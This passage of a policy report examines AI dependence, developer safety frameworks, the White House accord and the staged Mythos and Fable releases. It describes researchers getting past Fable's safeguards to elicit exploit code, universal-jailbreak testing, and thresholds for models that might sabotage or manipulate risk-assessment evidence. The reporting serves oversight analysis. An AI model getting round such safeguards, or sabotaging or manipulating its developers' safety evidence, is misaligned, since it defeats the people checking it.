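Short outages can also make a tool look essential when it isn't, because most people wait out a two-hour failure even if they have a substitute. They can also understate dependence, since an office may get through a day on yesterday's data but not a week. Delta's five days of disruption are therefore more informative than Google's three hours, though they also reflect how well one airline handled its recovery. An organization could avoid some of these problems by switching off its own tool for a period it chooses.

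The FSB suggests collecting estimates of the time and cost of switching from one AI service to another. This would be better than asking firms whether a service is important. The estimates would probably be too low, because a bank that has never switched wouldn't know everything to include, but an outage or a forced withdrawal would provide evidence to check them against.

### The missing question about approval

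Both methods provide evidence only on the second part of the three-part test, and mostly on growth in dependence. The British survey covers what firms use and how much it matters to them, but the published results don't show what each system's original approval allowed. A bank's high-materiality system would look the same in those results whether its validators had cleared it for exactly that job or as a minor experiment in 2023.

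The CrowdStrike and ION outages also don't show software being used beyond its approved limits. The CrowdStrike outage stopped millions of computers, but customers were using the software for security, as intended. Brokers were likewise using ION for its intended purpose, processing trades.

The American inventories could come closer to a test of drift, because they describe each tool's purpose and agencies update them every year. A researcher could see whether a 2024 pilot had a different purpose by 2028. The main obstacle is that some agencies don't give their AI uses a permanent identification number, so a tool is hard to track if its name changes. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name, and could follow only about half of the 2024 entries into the next year. The tools that changed most are probably overrepresented among the entries it couldn't follow.

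## What staged AI deployment commitments promise

Surveys and outages show how much people depend on software, but they give little evidence of what anyone approved it for. Written limits on AI models are easier to find because several developers publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, which sets conditions for developing and releasing their most capable models, and a usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with them. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also signed an accord with the White House.

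These documents control how dangerous a model may be and who may use it but, with one partial exception, don't limit how many essential functions may come to depend on it.

### Thresholds in the three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these two if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises safeguards for such models. These include *classifier guards*, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, though some trusted users are exempt from them. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

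Another threshold concerns the speed of AI research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold improvement in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Only the fourth threshold, on sabotage by AI systems, mentions reliance.

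OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, and must also have safeguards during development if the model reaches the "Critical" level.

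Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. Before widely releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company prepares a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. In announcing the third version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) extended this requirement to some large deployments inside Google, because a model can do harm before any customer has it.

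A bank's validators decide what a model is fit for, while developers under these frameworks decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. A model below every threshold can be released to anyone for any purpose the usage policy allows, and one above a threshold can still go on general sale once the company is satisfied with its safeguards. Developers usually release models to outside testers, then selected companies, then the public, but this order is mostly custom rather than a requirement, and no model moves to the next stage merely because a set time has passed.

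| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability, plus reliance in one case | Capability | Capability | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| Who decides | The company | Leadership, advised by an internal group | An internal governance body | Each company |
| Reversal | Free to pause | Board may overrule leadership | Company may revise the safety case after release | Company should fix problems it finds |
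| Grounds for relaxing | Recommendations apply only if rivals follow them | A rival's unguarded release | Rivals' failure to adopt similar rules (2025 version) | Voluntary throughout |
| Who checks | External reviewers of Risk Reports | Outside testers, when OpenAI sees a need | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" | An auditor the company hires |

### Reversing a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In November, it used a similar freedom to hold back the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

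Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company had to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version is weaker because it leaves the company free to pause but does not unconditionally require it to.

A pause also leaves customers with the models they already use. Withdrawing one of those models is harder because it would disrupt the customers who rely on it. FedRAMP gave the same reason for approving GCC High, which agencies had already built their work on. The frameworks put most of their conditions before release, when few people depend on the model. This runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because the company doesn't yet know how customers will use the model. The frameworks are much less useful once a model is safe enough to sell and so important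 that nobody wants it switched off.

### What rivals' conduct allows

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it reserved the right to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public announcement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had complied.

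Anthropic's clause works in the opposite direction. Its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it promises to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Google DeepMind likewise warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

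Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one developer stops to build protections while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each judges for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies changing its own commitments. The company that releases a model gets the sales, while everyone bears the danger (*local gain with shared risk*). One careless release by a fourth company could both give OpenAI grounds to loosen its requirements and release Anthropic from its conditional promises, though Anthropic's own plans, including its weapons protections, would remain in place.

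Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise in advance because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

### Promises that have changed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and is unusually candid in its log of the changes. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

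The rewrite of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic (2026) presented it as keeping what had worked and making the company's decisions more transparent. It added Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". Such public goals can still have some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of them almost three months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

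Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) drew attention to another change. OpenAI had once promised not to release a model above "medium" risk, and now it would release a "High" one with suitable safeguards. This is less clearly a loosening than the clause about rivals, even though it appears to be a bigger retreat. The old score counted the risk left after safeguards, while the new level describes what the model can do before them. OpenAI could therefore have released a very capable model under the old rule too, if its safeguards had brought the score down to medium.

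OpenAI also removed mass persuasion from its framework in 2025 and left it to other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. The two companies therefore disagreed about whether a similar danger belonged in a framework.

Promises about military use have changed as well. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses, saying it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Because promises can change in this way, the three-part test needs the original text as well as the current one.

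### Who checks the companies

Google DeepMind's 2026 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, calls the update an improvement but the governance section thin, because the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants them. Anthropic has gone further than either. Its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's.

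The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is supposed to make outside checks normal. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The controls should address cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems without authorization.

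The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports those that the companies agreed in December:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

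Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before its deadline for writing the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. There is no deadline for the auditor's findings. This resembles the arrangement that failed at FedRAMP, where Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed GCC High, except that FedRAMP at least had its own staff to review the product afterwards.

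The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, argued on the Pentagon's behalf against Anthropic's limits on Claude. The government thus monitors these promises while also being a large customer with an interest in fewer restrictions.

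A second federal arrangement, set up by an executive order of 2 June, is a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models. It is harder to assess because its framework was still confidential in September, when, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. A secret standard may improve a model's safety, but customers can't use it to check what the model was approved for.

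### One clause about reliance

Anthropic's framework addresses dependence in its fourth threshold, which covers AI systems that "are highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". The threshold appears in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Anthropic expects it to apply first to models that AI companies use heavily in their own work, and later perhaps to models in government and other high-stakes settings.

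However, the clause is narrow. It applies only if the system also has at least a moderate capacity to act on its own and to deceive people, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

A benefits agency that uses Claude to sort every claim it receives might meet the first conditions, because it relies heavily on the model and gives it access to sensitive records. But the threshold would not apply, because sabotage at the agency would not make a global catastrophe more likely, however cruel it was to claimants. The threshold also would not cover a month-long outage in which no claims were paid, because an outage isn't sabotage. The measures that Anthropic recommends above the threshold include monitoring, code review and limits on what models can reach, but not a working substitute for the model.

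A second passage concerns dependence on models within the safety process. Anthropic expects that once models can automate much of AI research, they may also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and it warns that they could then manipulate the evidence. Claude already has a part in this process, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic recommends stricter standards of evidence, which is sensible but does not ensure that enough people could still do the analysis without the model.

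OpenAI's framework is even less likely to cover dependence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it covers a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A long failure of a model that hospitals and banks could not work without might well be plausible and severe. But OpenAI measures dangers by testing what a model can do, and no such test can show how many hospitals have kept their old procedures. Dependence illustrates Zvi Mowshowitz's broader objection, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

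None of the three frameworks sets a threshold based on how many essential functions rely on a model or whether those functions have a substitute for it. The accord's controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment, which could stay the same while its customers became unable to do without it. The five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation all concern the developer's conduct: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier.

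This may be reasonable, because the frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes and a developer is poorly placed to decide how many suppliers a hospital should have. A threshold on dependence could also backfire by making a company restrict a model that was serving its customers well. But if the developer isn't responsible for noticing dependence, the customer or a regulator has to be, and few of the approvals described earlier gave anyone that job.

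The closest thing to a relevant promise is probably in ordinary product documentation, where Anthropic has offered developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly available model. That is plenty of time for a customer who can change one line of code and run some tests, but the Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude, even though it already had other suppliers under contract.

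### Limits in the usage policies

Usage policies come closer to controlling what customers build. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids using Claude to attack critical infrastructure or, outside special government agreements, to develop weapons. It also requires businesses in finance and several other fields to have a qualified person review Claude's output before it becomes final and to disclose that they used AI, but only in services for consumers. A bank that used Claude internally to help set its trading limits would not have to do either.

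OpenAI's October 2025 policy is broader and prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure, credit, national security and essential government services. Google's generative AI policy also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights, in fields such as finance and health care.

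These commitments limit a tool's authority, and growing authority is one of the four ways use can outgrow an approval. They are weaker against gradual change because none of them specifies how much review is enough. The electricity planner whose software sends out the schedule unless she objects within ten minutes could claim to be reviewing it. Such a rule would also not take into account the factory that has moved its night shift to suit her schedule. Policies that forbid using a model to attack a power grid do not stop the grid's operator from coming to depend on the model.

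### What a developer can see

Suppose a ministry sends each letter from the public to a chatbot and asks for a summary ending in "eligible" or "not eligible". At first, an official reads the summary beside the letter. A year later, a program reads only the last line and rejects every claim marked "not eligible". If the developer's usage policy requires human review, the ministry is now violating it, but the developer still receives the same kind of requests and can't tell from them that the ministry has removed the official.

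The number of requests is also a poor guide to how much a customer depends on an AI system. A ministry that sends it 20,000 letters a day may still have the staff who used to read them, while an electricity company that sends one request each morning may be unable to schedule its power stations without the answer. Monitoring works much better for the dangers the frameworks cover, since a request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious whoever sends it.

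Developers see less of how their models are used when another company resells them. Amazon, for example, runs AI models for customers through its Bedrock service and assures them that the models' developers do not receive their prompts. Palantir's customers use language models inside a product that Palantir designed, so the developer may know that Palantir is a customer but not which office relies on which function. In a classified network the developer may see nothing, so Anthropic had to depend on the Pentagon to report any breach of Anthropic's limits on Claude. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks.

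A developer could learn more by asking its customers which functions would stop without the model and how long a replacement would take. Its sales staff probably know part of the answer already, since customers who depend on a model tend to ask for guarantees that it will stay available and to complain when the developer retires an old version. But the developer has little financial reason to treat that information as a warning, because customers who can't leave will probably renew.

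## How staged AI releases have gone in practice

The best-documented staged releases are those of GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, and Anthropic's Mythos models, released in 2026. OpenAI took nine months to publish the full GPT-2. Anthropic released a restricted model first and a public one of the same class 63 days later. Three days after that, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off the public model.

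### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the time between releases allowed OpenAI to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

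In August OpenAI had four research organizations studying the models, including the unreleased full version. It planned to publish that version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It did not say how serious a finding would have to be.

Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, although in August the company had estimated that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

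OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought publication would help people detect GPT-2's output. It also wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. That last reason is weak, because stopping at the third stage would have been at least as useful an example.

Waiting was also becoming less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Oren Etzioni, who ran another institute that staged its release of a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The absence of misuse doesn't show that staging the release helped, since there would probably also have been none if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

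OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as files that anyone could download and copy, so it could delay the next stage but could not take back a model it had already released. Customers use Anthropic's Mythos models through Anthropic or its cloud partners, so Anthropic can withdraw them.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program of the same name that offered the model to its first users, a selected group of organizations, for defensive work. The company wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It still hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on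 a less dangerous model.

Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private Discord channel got past the restriction and into Mythos on the day of the announcement, using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

Officials were meanwhile encouraging wider use. Within hours of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about the model. Several large banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, began testing it at the two officials' urging. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although its parent department, the Pentagon, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury was also negotiating for access.

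Organizations without access looked for other ways to benefit. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, a source told S&P Global, and the Dutch bank ING was working with suppliers that had it. ING could therefore come to rely indirectly on a model it was not allowed to use.

Published counts of the participants vary because they cover different groups:

| Date in 2026 | Number | Who is counted |
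|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11, plus over 40 | Launch partners, plus additional organizations |
| 22 May | About 50 | Both of those groups |
| 2 June | About 150 | New organizations in more than 15 countries |
| 2 June | About 200 | Everyone, old and new |
| 26 June | Over 100 | US companies and agencies allowed to use Mythos 5, the next version |

The April announcement lists Anthropic and eleven others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the total of about 200. That total may overstate how many were using the model that day, because the new organizations had to meet security requirements before they could start. The new organizations included suppliers of power, water and health care.

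Partners also found more uses for the model. In April, Anthropic expected them to look for weaknesses in their own software. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many were also using it to write fixes and check new software before release. One partner bank had used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. These uses are all defensive, which fits the program's purpose. But a company that uses Mythos to check every new release may let its older checks lapse, and Anthropic's updates give no figures on how many partners kept their older checks.

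### How much of a head start defenders got

Project Glasswing was supposed to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. In open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, the model had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62%). Maintainers had repaired 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

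Anthropic released a public model of the same class 18 days later. It had expected many more repairs within the industry's usual 90 days. Those figures also leave out what partners fixed in their own code. Still, Patrick Garrity, a security researcher cited by the trade magazine Dark Reading, said less than 1% of the discovered flaws had been fixed by September. The head start was therefore short for the work to be done. How much that matters depends on whether the public model's safeguards could keep attackers from using it to find the same flaws.

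### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". It gave selected organizations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

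When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic can't have built all of Fable 5's safeguards in a week. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others in the weeks before launch. The best explanation for the dates is that the two posts applied different standards. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A week later it accepted strong but imprecise ones, which it admitted were "stricter than would be ideal". It had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry requests because it prioritised releasing Fable safely "as soon as we could".

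It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for *universal jailbreaks*, tricks that unlock a whole range of harmful tasks, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. That rules out very weak safeguards, but not moderately weak ones. If testers found a universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance (*e*<sup>−3</sup>) of finding none in 1,000 hours, so the result excludes only higher rates than that with 95% confidence. If 500 equally skilled attackers each spent 20 hours on Fable, or 10,000 hours in all, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 30 successes.

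The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they succeed, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days partly for that reason.

### The June shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

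The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This defence is fairly persuasive because Anthropic names the models and others can repeat the comparison. But it addresses only this bypass, and officials may have been more worried about what the next one would make possible.

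The same government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If the two sides had agreed in advance on which results should block a release, they might have avoided the order or argued about it before the public was using the model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. The proposal is sensible, although Anthropic would be helping to write the scale for judging its own products.

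Access came back in steps. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fable now had a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

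### What users lost in June

Some organizations were already using Mythos 5 when it was shut down. Parts of the NSA lost access, which could disrupt some of the agency's work, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). In Britain, the MP Alistair Carns wrote, in a post quoted by the trade site CXM (2026), that companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it when "a foreign government" switched it off.

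But the shutdown was a poor test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too little time for an organization such as a hospital to give up its old way of working. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the first participants kept Mythos Preview, which many early partners had been using for well over two months. The users most likely to have built something important on Mythos were therefore among the least affected. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts argued operators of industrial equipment didn't need Mythos in the first place.

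Anthropic could switch off a three-day-old model within hours, while the Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude from systems where people had used it for up to two years. Collingridge's dilemma would predict this difference. If the order on the new model had come a year later, it would probably have been much more disruptive, and the government might have hesitated to issue it.

Anthropic offers customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but this did not help them because the order gave the company no notice. Foreign customers had particular reason to worry, since the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners when Fable returned to the public worldwide.

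### Two readings of the 63 days

Demand and competition may have compressed the stages. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a close race with OpenAI, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. It expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. On 28 May, while it was still working on the safeguards, it told customers to expect models of this class within weeks. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that Mike Krieger, one of Anthropic's leaders, told Reuters the company considered both safety and business needs when it set prices. Fable then cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

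On the other reading, the stages worked. Anthropic had said in April that better safeguards would come before wider release, and they did. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests, which annoyed paying customers. A company that cared only about sales would have been more lenient. The one bypass that alarmed the government seems to have been minor. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

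In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It might have done this either to meet a deadline or to make sure the work was good enough.

The second reading seems more accurate about the order of events, since the safeguards came first. But Anthropic wanted to release "both safely and quickly", and the wish to release soon probably affected how good the safeguards had to be, at least in precision.

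The most useful evidence would be a dated document that set the required test results before anyone ran the tests. If Anthropic wrote one in April and Fable met its requirements in June, the stages worked as intended. If managers chose the launch date first and decided afterwards that the results were acceptable, the schedule determined the release. A month's delay after a failed test would also be useful evidence, because it would show that the tests could hold back a release. It would also help to have an outside count of serious attacks in which Fable gave help that weaker models couldn't have.

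### Later versions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and version 5.2 of each on 9 November. Both times the public and restricted versions came out on the same day, as they had in June. There was no repeat of the two months in which only selected organizations had a model of this class. The stages are now mainly different safeguards for different users, although Anthropic has also promised the US government earlier access for testing.

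In October, Anthropic replaced invitation-only access with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Each level includes the company's most capable models and "new models moving forward". A team that qualifies in October can therefore expect to use models that nobody had tested when it was approved, though Anthropic can still test each one before adding it.

On the three-part test, Mythos is a weak case of drift beyond a limit, because the April restriction applied to a particular model, Anthropic published each expansion, and people tested Fable 5 before its release. It is less clear whether dependence has grown. The program expanded from about 50 organizations to about 200 in two months, and many of them make software that others rely on. Anthropic selected the organizations by how much damage an attack on them could do, but Anthropic's announcements contain no comparable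 estimate of what would happen if they lost the model.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of the Mythos record comes from Anthropic, so independent checks matter. The broadest, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers earlier promises. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model.

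The scores are based on what companies had disclosed. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so the study can't establish how many promises were broken. It shows that the public often can't tell whether a company has kept its promises, which is nearly as serious as a broken promise for anyone deciding whether to rely on the company.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had more access. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right,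 the reason for confidence weakens with each more capable version, even if the safeguards don't get worse.

The following month METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but without that evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

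On 10 November, the day after it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The same month, it held back the general release of new advanced models. This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer will stop between stages when it has something to sell. But the evidence is very recent, and a pause of a few weeks costs a developer much less than a pause of a year.

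Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't establish how common these views are. But staff who know the unreleased models have information that customers lack, and many would gain financially from a release, so their doubts deserve some weight.

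Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It doesn't prevent dependence either. METR thinks most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI helping with research, so the company may already find it hard to keep up its pace without models the public has never used.

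## Which controls have kept use within limits

Anthropic could hold back its newest models because no customer was using them yet. Keeping a tool within limits is harder once people rely on it, and most of the controls for doing so were developed outside the AI companies' safety frameworks.

### Planned outages at Google

Google's programs use a shared internal service called Chubby to determine, for example, which of several computers is in charge of a task. Chubby failed so rarely that teams assumed it never would, and they built products that failed when it did.

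Google's engineers responded by adding planned outages to Chubby. They set a target for the share of time a service should work and treat the rest as permitted downtime. If real failures have not used up Chubby's permitted downtime in a quarter, the engineers take it down on purpose. With a target of 99.9%, for example, a 91-day quarter allows about 131 minutes of downtime. If real failures took 40 minutes, the engineers could switch the service off for another 91 minutes. A team that has started to depend on Chubby therefore discovers the dependence within a few months, while its product is still easy to change.

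According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from the company's book on running large systems, users "build on the reality of what you offer", whatever the supplier has promised. Planned outages keep a service's actual reliability close to the promised level. They counter *trust bred by past success*, because users never see the long run without outages that would persuade them to drop their backups.

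Rare failures matter because they add up. If a product needs two services that each work 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, both are working 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998 of the time, or 99.8%. The product can do no better than that, and its own faults will make it worse. More required services lower the ceiling further:

| Required services, each at 99.9% | Best possible availability | Hours down per year |
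|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 9 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 18 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 44 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 87 |

If the services always failed at the same time, the ceiling would stay at 99.9% no matter how many there were. Shared causes of failure help in this case, but they hurt an organization that keeps a second service as a backup for the first.

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017) describes how Google accounts for the downtime a service inherits from the systems it depends on. As a rule of thumb, anything a service can't work without should be down only a tenth as much as the service itself. A service with a 99.99% target may be down for 53 minutes a year. If it needs five others that each reach 99.999%, they use up about 26 minutes, which leaves 27 for its own faults. If a service exceeds its allowance, its team stops making changes, apart from urgent security fixes and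 repairs to whatever went wrong, until downtime is back within the allowance.

JPMorgan also set a numerical limit on value at risk, but managers granted an exception when the office exceeded it. Google's rule sets the consequence in advance, so nobody has to argue for it during a crisis. Treynor and colleagues don't report how often managers override the rule.

The evidence for planned outages is mostly Google's own account, which doesn't say how many dependencies the outages removed. Planned outages also test only short failures, and an office that can cope without a tool for 90 minutes may not be able to cope for a week. Google owned both Chubby and the products that used it, whereas a supplier that deliberately cut off paying customers would soon lose some of them.

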